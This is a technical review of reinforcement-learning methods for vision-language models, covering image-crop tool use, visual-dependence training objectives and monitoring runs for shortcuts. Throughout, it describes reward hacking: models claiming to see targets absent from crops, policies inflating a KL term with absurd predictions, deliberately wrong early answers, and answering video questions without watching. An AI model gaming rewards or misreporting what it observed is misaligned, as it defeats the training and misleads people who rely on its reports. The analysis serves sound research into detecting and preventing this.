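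VEG can be near zero because the model was already sure of the correct answer, because the crop missed the target, or because the model ignored a good crop. The last column of the table helps identify the first case. When Wang and colleagues left out calls with a gap already above 0.95, Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG rose to 0.55, so its crops had a large effect when it wasn't already sure of the correct answer. DeepEyes' average rose only to 0.10.

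Wang and colleagues also classified whole responses, calling one "calibrated" if the gap before the first call was at most 0.95, at least one crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more, and the model stopped in time. Only 8% of DeepEyes' responses met all three conditions, compared with 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45% of Mini-o3's. Calibrated responses accounted for all of Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy gain from tools. The researchers conclude that the gains are concentrated in a minority of responses. In many of the others, they argue, the crops don't affect the answer, or they do but the model plans its calls badly.

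This concentration follows partly from the definition. VEG measures movement toward the correct option, so the calibrated group consists of responses that a crop helped. Responses that already had the right answer with near certainty had almost no room to improve, so they fall outside the group. The distribution of VEG over individual calls is better evidence. VEG was within 0.01 of zero for 81% of DeepEyes' calls, 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29% of Mini-o3's.

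### What models say about their crops

Crop faithfulness is the agreement between what a model says about a returned crop and what the crop shows. It needs its own test because a crop can influence an answer even when the model describes it wrongly. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on V*. The researchers let each model make its first tool call, then replaced the result with either a crop centered on the target or a random crop without the target. A judge model decided whether the next part of the response claimed that the target was visible.

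| Model | Denied a target that was there | Claimed a target that was absent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible in nearly every crop and in 98% of plain black images. CodeV, which Hou and colleagues trained to crop the right region, nearly always reported the target as not visible. It often then zoomed again and answered correctly. Both models scored close to 50% overall, the score a model would get by giving the same response every time. On a test with only one kind of crop, one of them would have scored almost perfectly.

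The judge appears reliable here. On the replaced crops, it agreed with human annotators 95.6% of the time.

DeepEyes' false claims may arise because it usually produces an answer before it receives the crop. In one response, it described a cart as green, chose that option, and only then called the tool. It stated or implied an answer before the crop on 88% of questions, and its final answer matched in 95% of those cases. Pixel Reasoner did this on only 22% of questions and CodeV on 8%, so their errors must have other causes.

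Zhao and colleagues then repeated DeepEyes' training with its released code and tracked the model over 80 steps. Its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. When a crop didn't contain the target, the model claimed to see it 51.7% of the time at the start and 100% of the time at the end. By then, it scored 85.5% on V* with tools, only about 2 points more than without them. On HR-Bench 4K, a benchmark of high-resolution photographs, it scored 2 points lower with tools than without them.

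Their explanation is that many training questions don't require zooming, and that fewer require it as the model improves. A response can then ignore or misdescribe the crop and still earn full reward. The timing fits this explanation, but the run also included DeepEyes' bonus for calling the tool, which may have encouraged the same behavior. Separating the two possible causes would require matched runs with and without the bonus.

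### Rewarding crops of the right region

Hou and colleagues address this by rewarding what the tool returns. In CodeV's training, the judge model Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives the question and each returned image, but not the policy's reasoning or code. According to the printed instructions, a crop scores 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. The program averages these scores over the calls in a response and adds the result, with a smaller weight, to the answer reward. Obvious misuse, such as using image files as a notepad, earns a negative score. On questions that don't require visual search, the tool score stays close to zero unless the model misuses a tool.

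The score of 0.25 for an irrelevant crop looks exploitable, because a useless crop gets a higher reward than a direct answer if responses without a tool call get no tool reward. There is no sign that the policy exploited this, since the average number of calls fell during training while the tool reward rose. Averaging the crop scores also discourages extra bad crops, because one good crop scores 1 alone but 0.625 when combined with an irrelevant one.

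Another weakness is that a very large crop can contain the target without making it easier to see. The judge is instructed to give low scores to large or cluttered crops, and the supervised examples train the model to crop tightly. But in one failure that Hou and colleagues report, CodeV's final crop covered 73% of the photograph.

Under Hou and colleagues' test, 80% of CodeV's correct answers on V* had at least one crop showing an object from the question, compared with 59% for DeepEyes. CodeV's average accuracy on perception benchmarks was 69.7%. A model trained from the same starting point with only an answer reward averaged 67.5% and gradually stopped using tools.

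But the reward doesn't depend on what the model says about the crop. If the model crops the right region, denies seeing the target, and crops it again, the response still gets an average tool score of 1. This would allow the false denials that Zhao and colleagues found, though it doesn't explain why they are so common. Human annotators in that study judged that 67.5% of CodeV's first crops showed the target, barely more than DeepEyes' 66.3%. CodeV's advantage in Hou and colleagues' test may therefore come partly from later crops, since one good crop is enough to pass. But Hou and colleagues also found that most V* responses used only one call, which is hard to reconcile with a model that usually denies seeing the target and zooms again. Differences in prompts or image size might explain the conflict.

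Hou and colleagues also replaced all of CodeV's crops with random ones. This changed its later tool calls in 44.5% of responses but its final answer in only 8.9%. For DeepEyes, the figures were 0.5% and 5.2%. CodeV responds much more to its crops than DeepEyes does, but it can usually reach the same answer without them.

### Crediting a change in the answer

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, rewarding a tool call when the answer improves after it. The training program interrupts the response twice, once just before the tool call and once after the model has reasoned about the result. Each time, it adds the marker for an answer and lets the model write one. An ordinary answer checker gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if the model gives no answer. The credit for the call is the second score minus the first.

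Feng and colleagues compared this with adding the two scores:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +2 |
| Right | Right | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 |

Adding the scores led to a new exploit. The first interruption makes the model complete an answer from whatever it has written, so the model can raise its score by writing its conclusion early. The model trained on the sum improved fastest at first, then leveled off and finished below ordinary GRPO. It averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the model trained on the difference. An early conclusion raises both scores equally, so the difference doesn't change.

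TACO also changes which tokens receive the advantage from the final answer. If the model was right both before and after the tool call, only the reasoning before the call gets credit for the answer. If the call turned a right answer into a wrong one, TACO penalizes only the code and the later reasoning. If the answer was wrong both times, TACO doesn't penalize the call, so that training doesn't discourage tool use on hard questions. Removing this step lowered the average from 72.0% to 70.0%.

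Taking the difference may allow another exploit, in which the model learns to answer wrongly before the call even when it could answer correctly. Suppose all eight responses to a question end with the correct answer, but one of them would have answered wrongly before the call. That response gets a difference of +2 and the others get 0, so its advantage is +2.65. This part of the objective has a weight of only 0.15, but it applies to the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the wrong early answer. Since all the final answers are correct, no other part of the reward offsets this advantage. A trainer could watch for the exploit by tracking accuracy at the first interruption. If it falls while final accuracy holds steady, the model may be using the exploit.

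The difference also includes the effect of everything that happens after the call, including the extra reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' results, DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after a random crop, so a before-and-after comparison can reward a call whose image contributed nothing. Interrupting the model a third time, after a random crop, would separate the image's effect from the rest, but it would require more computation.

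### Selecting questions that still need zooming

Zhao and colleagues changed the training questions instead of rewarding the content of crops. They trained their model, FaithTwI, on questions about objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in high-resolution images. A segmentation model locates the objects, so the program can produce the correct crop for each one. A vision-language model writes the questions and removes any that it can answer without the image.

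At each training step, the current policy answers candidate questions without tools, first from the whole image and then from the whole image plus the correct crop. A question enters training only if the crop raises accuracy by a set amount. For example, a strong candidate is a question that the model answers correctly 25% of the time without the crop and 75% with it. If later training raises accuracy without the crop to 75%, the question no longer helps and drops out. This check selects questions that need a closer look, unlike the visual-necessity audit, which tests whether a question needs the image at all.

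The check works only if the policy's direct answers show what it can see without zooming. A model that relies on zooming may answer poorly without it, so too many questions would appear to need a crop. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a bonus for correct answers given without tools. It applies only when at least 6 of the 12 responses to a question are correct and at least 3 of those are direct answers.

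Without question selection, this bonus caused the opposite of DeepEyes' problem. Tool use fell below 1% by step 24, and accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, which has even larger images, was 71.5% instead of 77.3%. With both the bonus and question selection, the model still used the tool in 88.8% of responses at the end of training.

The full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 78.5% to 90.1%. In the test with replaced crops, FaithTwI correctly recognized whether the target was present 94.5% of the time. Its tool also seems useful, since removing it at test time lowered HR-Bench 8K accuracy from 77.3% to 71.5%. The ablations show which parts matter:

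| Training | Correct claims about crops | V* | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| No bonus for direct answers | 92.6% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| No selection and no bonus | 91.9% | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| No unanswerable questions | 91.5% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| No supervised examples | 51.9% | 88.0% | 73.3% |

Question selection and the bonus together added more than 5 points on HR-Bench 8K, but nothing on V* and less than 3 points to crop faithfulness. The supervised examples improved crop faithfulness far more. Without them, the model's responses described the target as visible in 96.3% of random crops, almost as often as DeepEyes's did, even though the model trained on selected questions.

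Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can learn faithful tool use from the right training data without direct supervision of its reasoning, but the ablation doesn't support that for the method as a whole. In the supervised examples, the reasoning after each crop describes the image and states whether the target is fully visible, partly visible or absent. Some examples also show the model recovering from a crop that missed the target. There are only 1,000 examples, but they teach exactly the behavior the test measures, and reinforcement learning on suitable questions then seems to preserve it.

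*S1-VL* applies a similar idea before reinforcement learning. It converts an example trace to reasoning alone when the trace's image operation adds little information. This teaches the model that it can skip the tool, but unlike FaithTwI's selection, the conversion doesn't adjust as the model improves.

### Costs and results compared

All four training methods below start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and include supervised training on tool use before reinforcement learning. The V* scores are those reported by each model's developers:

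| Method | Main extra cost | V* before | V* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeVision | A list of required tools for each question, and target boxes for crops | 74.6% | 83.7% |
| CodeV | A 32B judge that scores returned images during training | 75.0% | 84.8% |
| TACO | Two short extra answers per response with a tool call | 76.4% | 89.6% |
| FaithTwI | Questions with known target locations, repeatedly checked against the current policy | 78.5% | 90.1% |

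TACO adds the least work during reinforcement learning, because it reuses the answer checker and needs no judge to score the calls, though Feng and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to clean the training data beforehand. FaithTwI's selection takes more work. Over 40 steps, the program made 48,299 checks and accepted a question in 22.6% of them. Each check required answers with and without the correct crop. But FaithTwI needed only 1,000 supervised examples, while CodeV used 333,000.

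The accuracy figures aren't enough to rank the methods. Scores for the same untrained model range from 74.6% to 78.5%, so differences in testing alone can account for about 4 points. With 191 questions, a score near 90% also has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The methods differ in their training data as well as their rewards.

High accuracy is also weak evidence of crop faithfulness. CodeV scored 84.8% on V* in its developers' tests but reported most of the targets it was shown as absent. FaithTwI without its supervised examples scored 88.0% but reported almost every absent target as present. Zhao and colleagues did not test CodeVision or TACO, so the higher V* scores of those two models are not evidence that they describe their crops accurately.

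## Adding a visual-dependence term to the training objective

Some developers add a term to the training objective and leave the questions and the reward unchanged. For each response, the training program computes how likely the policy was to write each token given the real image, and how likely it would have been given a damaged copy. This comparison requires no judge, labels or tools. Training then pushes the two sets of probabilities apart. For example, if a bar chart peaks in 2016, a policy that reads the bars should become unsure of "2016" when black squares cover them, while a policy that always names the last year in the question would answer as before.

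### The PAPO objective

The method that later work most often builds on is PAPO, from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They examined 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misread images. PAPO changes each GRPO step as follows:

1. The policy writes five responses to a question with the real image, and each gets an advantage as usual.
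2. The program makes a copy of the image and blacks out each square of 14 by 14 pixels with a probability of 60%.
3. The policy processes the same responses again with the masked copy, which gives a second probability for every token.
4. The update raises the GRPO objective and the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

The full objective, which training maximizes, is

J = J_GRPO + γ KL(π_real ‖ π_mask) − η₁ H(π_real) − η₂ H(π_mask)

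π_real and π_mask are the same model's predictions given the real and masked images, γ is the weight on visual dependence, and H is entropy. The entropy penalties are a safeguard that some runs leave out. J_GRPO includes GRPO's ordinary KL penalty.

All runs used ViRL39K. These are average accuracies over nine test scores:

| Baseline | 3B, baseline | 3B, PAPO | 7B, baseline | 7B, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
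| GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| GRPO without reference KL penalty | 50.2% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| DAPO with entropy penalty | – | – | 62.3% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that PAPO brings relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%. The largest gain is over a 7B DAPO run that collapsed late in training, and adding only an entropy penalty to DAPO achieves most of that gain. Removing the reference KL penalty from GRPO also achieves most of PAPO's gain at 7B. At 3B, PAPO still outperforms every baseline tested by 2 to 3 points.

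About 60% of the 7B model's gain over GRPO comes from one benchmark, which asks models to count objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy on it rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Wang and colleagues also rechecked 60 questions that the GRPO model had misread, and the PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because the GRPO model would also have got some of them right on a second attempt.

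### How a policy can exploit the term

No reward depends on what the policy predicts for a masked image, so the policy can raise the divergence by changing those predictions without getting any better at reading real images.

Suppose 2016 and 2019 are the only plausible answers to the chart question, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the real chart. When masking hides the bars, a sensible policy might give each answer 0.5. The divergence is

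0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the policy gives 2016 a probability of 0.01 and 2019 a probability of 0.99 when the bars are hidden. The divergence becomes

0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8

The term is ten times larger, although the policy reads the real chart exactly as before. The only change is that, when the chart is hidden, the policy now gives 2016 a probability of just 0.01, with no basis for doing so. Reading the chart better would increase the term much less. Even if the policy became completely certain of 2016 with the real chart, the divergence from an even guess would rise only to 0.69. But the divergence can grow without limit as the probability of 2016 with the hidden chart falls, and lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the divergence to about 8.

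The term also does not depend on which answer is correct. A policy that misreads the real chart and gives 2019 a probability of 0.9 still gets 0.37. *CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) criticizes PAPO for this, arguing that pushing predictions apart on wrong responses reinforces misreadings.

The term also causes a problem on questions that a model can answer from the text alone, which are common in ViRL39K. A good policy should answer these the same way when the image is masked, but the term encourages the policy to change its answer. Wang and colleagues tested for side effects by adding random-noise images to text-only exam questions. The 7B GRPO model scored 50.8% and the 7B PAPO model scored 50.6%, so PAPO did no visible harm on this test.

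### Collapse and the attempts to prevent it

This exploit occurred in practice when the 7B model was trained with γ at 0.02 and no entropy penalties. The model began mixing irrelevant words and numbers into its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% less related to the question than the GRPO model's, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to increase the term by writing highly unpredictable text.

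Several measurements changed as the run collapsed:

- The training reward fell.
- The share of tokens whose probability ratio exceeded the upper clipping limit kept rising. Wang and colleagues call this an early sign.
- Entropy rose with both the real and the masked image.
- The visual-dependence loss dropped sharply. The main text describes this as a fall in the divergence itself, but the loss is presumably the negative of the divergence, so the divergence probably shot up.

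Larger models, higher weights (γ) and heavier masking made collapse more likely. At 3B, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 49.9% as γ went from 0.005 to 0.02, then fell to 34.4% when training collapsed at 0.04. At 7B, training was stable at 0.01 but collapsed at 0.02. Blacking out the whole image caused earlier collapse and worse results than masking part of it, perhaps because it teaches the policy to react to whether an image is present, regardless of its content.

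Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the unstable 7B run:

| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reference KL penalty | Prevented | 60.4% |
| Penalty on entropy with the real image | Prevented | 61.1% |
| Penalty on entropy with the masked image | Delayed | – |
| Penalty on both entropies | Prevented | 61.7% |

They chose the entropy penalties because entropy had risen during collapse with both the real and the masked image. Penalizing entropy with the real image discourages random text. The benefit of the masked-image penalty is less obvious. In the chart example, the absurd prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for the even guess, so a true entropy penalty would favor the absurd prediction.

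However, Wang and colleagues estimate masked-image entropy from the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated from the real image. This estimate averages 0.69 for the even guess and 4.1 for the absurd prediction. At their 7B weights, switching to the absurd prediction would gain 0.07 from the divergence and lose 0.17 to the penalty. This can't fully explain the collapse, since the masked-image penalty alone only delayed it. By the same arithmetic, the penalty also outweighs the gain from ordinary visual dependence, so steadier training may account for part of the 7B improvement.

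These figures use the standard KL divergence. The estimator printed in the paper inverts the probability ratio. With that version, the absurd prediction's score would rise from 3.8 to about 76, making the exploit worthwhile despite the penalty. Anyone reusing PAPO should check which version the code computes.

Even with both penalties set to 0.01, the 7B run collapsed late in training. It still averaged 59.4%, slightly above GRPO, and scored 92.5% on counting, so a developer who looked only at the final average could have missed the collapse.

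### Adding a harmlessly altered image

A policy can also become sensitive to any change in an image, including changes that don't affect the answer. *PRPO* (2026) notes that a high divergence can result from either this brittleness or robust visual grounding. Gao and colleagues address the problem with a third version of each image.

Their method, DVRP, uses the original image, a masked copy and a copy with added noise. Its objective is

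J = J_GRPO + 0.01 KL(π_real ‖ π_mask) − 0.01 KL(π_real ‖ π_noise) − 0.05 [H(π_noise) + H(π_mask)]

The objective adds the masked-image term to reward the policy for changing its predictions when visual information is removed, and subtracts the noise term to penalize it for changing them when the information is still there. If noise changed the policy's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the noise penalty would cancel the reward for the same change under masking.

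The final term penalizes entropy and is meant to prevent a different kind of collapse. Without it, a policy could make its predictions agree on the original and noisy images by spreading probability evenly over all tokens, which would make the responses useless.

Gao and colleagues checked that the two alterations behave differently. On the untrained 7B model, noise barely changed average accuracy on general reasoning (42.9% to 42.7%), while masking lowered it to 27.5%. For mathematics, they masked 60% of the squares and started with strong noise that faded almost to zero by the end of training. For medical images, they masked only 20% and used weaker noise, because small lesions disappear easily. Raising this masked share to 60% reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 71.4%.

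The noise term does not prevent the exploit in the chart example. Black squares are easy to recognize, so a policy could behave normally on noisy images and still make absurd predictions on masked ones. If the program computes entropy in the usual way, the entropy term would even strengthen the exploit, because the confident absurd prediction has lower entropy than the even guess. Together, the two terms would give the absurd prediction an extra 0.07.

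A realistic comparison image would be harder for the model to recognize as a test. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a method that rewards the model for changing its output when a similar but misleading image replaces the original. This works only if the correct answer differs between the two images.

### Whether higher scores show more looking

Gao and colleagues report these 7B averages on six benchmark scores for general reasoning:

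| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 63.7% |
| DVRP with GRPO | 65.2% |

The DVRP paper reports retraining the baselines, yet most of their scores match those in the PAPO paper to within rounding, which is very unlikely for independent runs. The table also leaves out PAPO with DAPO, whose published scores average 65.7% on the same six tests. So there is little evidence that DVRP is more accurate than the best version of PAPO.

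The match also helps explain the weak DAPO model in Gao and colleagues' blind tests. Five of its six scores with real images equal those of the 7B DAPO run that Wang and colleagues describe as collapsed. If it was the same model, we can learn little about healthy DAPO training from its behavior without images.

Even a reliable gain in accuracy wouldn't show that a policy relies more on the image. Blind training also raises scores, and Ye and colleagues found that long training with real images can reduce visual grounding while benchmark scores stay high. Gao and colleagues' blind tests covered GRPO and DAPO but not DVRP.

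PAPO and DVRP train a policy to behave differently when much of the image is missing, so its accuracy may fall on blank images even if it reads real ones no better. Running the missing blind test would therefore give only limited evidence of better image reading. Pair accuracy is a fairer test because both images are intact. A trainer could also inspect responses to masked images. Uncertainty about hidden bars would be a good sign, while confident answers that contradict the original chart would suggest that the policy is exploiting the visual-dependence term.

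PAPO's effect on visual skill is also uncertain. Rezaei and colleagues tested PAPO and GRPO on seven benchmarks. At 3B parameters, PAPO averaged 38.1% and GRPO 37.8%. At 7B, they report an average of 46.8% for PAPO, but its seven scores average 45.9%, below GRPO's 46.7%.

### Limiting the term or using it as a weight

CPPO, Rezaei and colleagues' own method, limits how much the policy can gain from divergence. It compares the original image with a harmlessly altered copy and a badly damaged one, and uses the loss

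L = −log [exp(−D₊/τ) / (exp(−D₊/τ) + exp(−D₋/τ))]

D₊ is the divergence from the harmless copy, D₋ is the divergence from the damaged copy, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds. If D₊ is 0 and τ is 1, the loss is 0.53 for the even guess in the chart example and 0.02 for the absurd prediction. The absurd prediction still lowers the loss, but an even more extreme one can reduce it by at most another 0.02.

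CPPO applies this loss only to responses with positive advantages, and only to the half of their tokens whose entropy rises most when the image is damaged. Applying it to every token lowered average accuracy from 38.6% to 36.2% in a smaller experiment. In the main runs, CPPO averaged 40.0% at 3B, 2.2 points above GRPO, and 48.2% at 7B, 1.5 points above GRPO.

Selecting tokens by entropy can miss visual corrections. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) points out that an image may replace one confident prediction with another. If the policy gives 2019 a probability of 0.9 from the text alone and 2016 a probability of 0.9 with the chart, the entropy is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 1.76.

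Training can also use the divergence to direct updates without maximizing it. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that only a small share of tokens in a typical response depend strongly on the image. Its method, VPPO, updates only the 40% of tokens with the highest divergence and gives more weight to responses whose average divergence is high. This removes the direct incentive to make absurd predictions, but some incentive remains because a correct response with high divergence still gets a larger update.

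### Correcting for text bias after training

The same comparison can also change a trained model's answers without changing its weights. *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, ICCV 2025) does this in a step called text-bias calibration.

In one of their examples, points A, B and C lie on a circle with center O, angle AOB is 110°, and the task is to find angle ACB. The model answered 55°, which would be correct if C were on the longer arc between A and B. In the diagram, C is on the shorter arc, so the answer is 125°. The model apparently defaulted to the more familiar arrangement.

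To correct such errors, the program computes each token's score, or logit, with and without the image. It then uses

corrected score = score with image + γ × (score with image − score without image)

Here γ sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to PAPO's γ. Suppose the model scores 2019 above 2016 by 2.0 from the text alone and by 0.5 with the chart. The chart has reduced the difference but left 2019 ahead. With γ at 0.8, the corrected difference is 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 2.0), or −0.7, so the model now scores 2016 higher. If 2019 was correct, the correction has introduced an error.

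Average accuracy on geometry rose only slightly, from 37.6% to 38.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 40.9% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from Hint-GRPO itself, which gives the policy the first steps of a solution when it can't solve a training problem alone. On one benchmark, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% without the correction to 46.7% with γ at 0.8, then fell to 44.7% at 1.6.

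Because the correction happens after training, the policy can't learn to exploit it. But the correction only amplifies whatever effect the image already has, including the effect of a misreading, and can't improve how well the model reads a diagram.

### What a trainer pays

| Method | Extra computation | Main settings | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Steps take 19% longer at 3B and 42% longer at 7B | Weight, masked share, two entropy penalties | Collapsed when a working weight was doubled |
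| DVRP | Each response needs two more sets of predictions | Three weights, masked share, noise strength and schedule | Includes an entropy penalty against collapse |
| CPPO | Training takes 39% longer at 3B | Weight, share of tokens, τ, two sets of image changes | Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the best weight was doubled |
| Text-bias calibration | None in training, but two predictions per token in use | Correction strength | Cannot destabilize training |

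Gao and colleagues report that each DVRP training step takes roughly 1,000 to 2,000 seconds on four A800 GPUs, but they give no comparable time for GRPO. DVRP's settings also differ between mathematics and medicine, so a new kind of image may require another search for settings.

Extra training time might also improve an ordinary GRPO run. Rezaei and colleagues tested this by training a 3B model with GRPO for twice as long. Its average on four benchmarks rose from 38.7% to 39.5%, while CPPO reached 40.5% with less added time. Wang and colleagues' 7B results suggest first running two comparisons that take less compute: GRPO without its reference KL penalty, and DAPO with an entropy penalty. PAPO beat these by only 0.2 and 0.9 points, and neither needs a second set of predictions from a masked image.

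## Watching the run and deciding when to intervene

A trainer who looks only at the final score can miss a collapse like the one in Wang and colleagues' 7B PAPO run. The reward curve is an even weaker guide. It shows only how often the verifier gave reward on the training questions, so a shortcut and careful reading can produce the same curve. To tell them apart, a trainer has to save checkpoints (copies of the model) during the run and test them on held-out questions.

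### Visual skill can fall while scores rise

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 400 steps with real images, in two independent runs. They tested the checkpoints on geometry questions and, for pair accuracy, on their 600 pairs of coordinate plots with named points:

| Step | Geometry accuracy, run 1 | Pair accuracy, run 1 | Geometry accuracy, run 2 | Pair accuracy, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
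| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 150 | 0.463 | 0.465 | 0.446 | 0.468 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

Geometry accuracy more than doubled, but both models were worse at finding points after training than before. Their point-finding scores fell by only 4.8 and 4.2 points, but both 95% intervals exclude zero. There was no sign of either decline in the first 150 steps.

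A benchmark score can also stay nearly flat while many individual answers change. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the model went from wrong to right on 70 of the 601 geometry questions and from right to wrong on 67, a net gain of only three.

The cause of the loss is unclear because these runs differed from Ye and colleagues' other Geometry3K runs in several ways. They were longer, trained the vision encoder as well, used unfiltered questions and computed the reward differently. A 7B model trained for 100 steps with a frozen encoder gained 3.5 points on the same pairs, so the loss isn't inevitable. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on simple games and navigation improved answers to questions about those scenes. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, rose from 42.2% to 51.9% on a grid game. But *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025)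 reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning rewards lowered its perception performance by 7%. Whether perception improves or declines seems to depend on the model and the training recipe, so a trainer has to measure it separately in each run.

### Skill can keep rising after reward levels off

The opposite mistake is to stop training because the reward has stopped rising. When Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model on constructed scenes, its reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but its accuracy on held-out scenes with 20 points kept rising. That accuracy was 0.470 before training, 0.675 at step 10, 0.800 at step 30 and 0.910 at step 100.

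Half of that reward was for format, so a reward of 0.97 with perfect formatting means that 94% of the answers were correct. If every question were equally easy, about 27% of the groups of five responses would still contain a wrong answer, enough for GRPO to keep learning. The 20-point scenes were also more crowded than the training scenes, leaving more room for improvement. Ye and colleagues also restarted the training program at steps 30, 50 and 75. Each restart made the current model the new reference for the KL penalty, which may have helped the model keep changing.

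### Temporal hacking

Another shortcut in video is to answer from one or two frames and ignore the rest. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (February 2025) named this "temporal hacking". The paper used ordinary supervised training on videos with text, but described it as reinforcement learning in which a good match between text and video was the reward. In one example from the film *Zootopia*, the model relied on only the last two frames of a scene.

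The paper measures how much a video-caption pair encourages this with a score called temporal perplexity:

temporal perplexity = loss with one random frame − loss with the full video

The loss is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the caption's tokens. If the loss is 2.0 with one frame and 1.4 with the full video, the score is the difference, 0.6. A caption such as "a man stands in a kitchen" would score near zero, because one frame is enough to predict it. Models trained on high-scoring pairs did better on video benchmarks and spread their attention over more frames. Adding low-scoring pairs didn't help.

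The remedy is to change the training questions. Software tracks each person or object through the video and records its position, appearance and actions. The model then gets some of these details from a few random frames and has to fill in the subject's whole path, which it can't do from a single frame.

Adding this data raised accuracy from 54.6% to 58.8% on the video benchmark MVBench but lowered it from 53.4% to 52.6% on another, VideoMME. Adding an equal amount of ordinary video data instead raised MVBench accuracy to 57.7%, so almost three quarters of the gain there didn't require the new questions.

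### A sudden change during training

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked a possible video shortcut during reinforcement learning. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on video questions, giving 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. Each tested checkpoint answered 640 five-option questions about real videos from the NExT-QA dataset, once with the frames in order and once with the same frames shuffled. The "visual-hacking score" is the share of answers that stayed the same.

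The score was between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24 and stayed there. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. The rise is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 3 points with 640 questions. Xu concluded that the model had abruptly learned to answer without watching the video.

To discourage this, Xu added a penalty to the reward:

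r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the correct format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same with shuffled frames. The strength of the penalty is λ. After the scores had leveled off, the results were as follows, with the last three columns calculated from Xu's figures:

| λ | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Correct, unchanged | Correct, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
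|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

A stronger penalty produced fewer unchanged answers but also lowered accuracy by up to 27 points. According to Xu, the shortcut had inflated accuracy, and the penalty removed that inflation, leaving the answers that depend on the video.

### How the penalty can reward mistakes

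The reward formula suggests another explanation. These are the rewards for responses in the correct format:

| Answer with ordered frames | Answer with shuffled frames | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Same or different | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct | Different | 1 | 1 |

With λ at 1, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling. The difference is only 0.1, but GRPO magnifies it. Suppose four of five responses are correct and unchanged, and the fifth is wrong. The wrong response gets an advantage of +2.0 and each correct one gets −0.5, so training makes the mistake more likely.

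Whether wrong answers get more reward than correct ones on average depends on how often shuffling changes the answer. If a correct answer stays the same with probability u, its average reward is 1 − u when λ is 1 and 1 − 2u when λ is 2. A wrong answer gets 0.1 on average, which is more than a correct one gets if u exceeds 0.9 with λ at 1, or 0.45 with λ at 2. Early in training, the model gave the same answer after shuffling about 76% of the time. If correct answers in the training set were equally stable, their average reward with λ at 2 was −0.52, lower than that of wrong answers.

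The results fit this explanation. Raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the share of correct, unchanged answers by 40 points. About two thirds of that net reduction came from a 27-point rise in wrong answers, and the rest came from a 13-point rise in correct answers that changed with shuffling.

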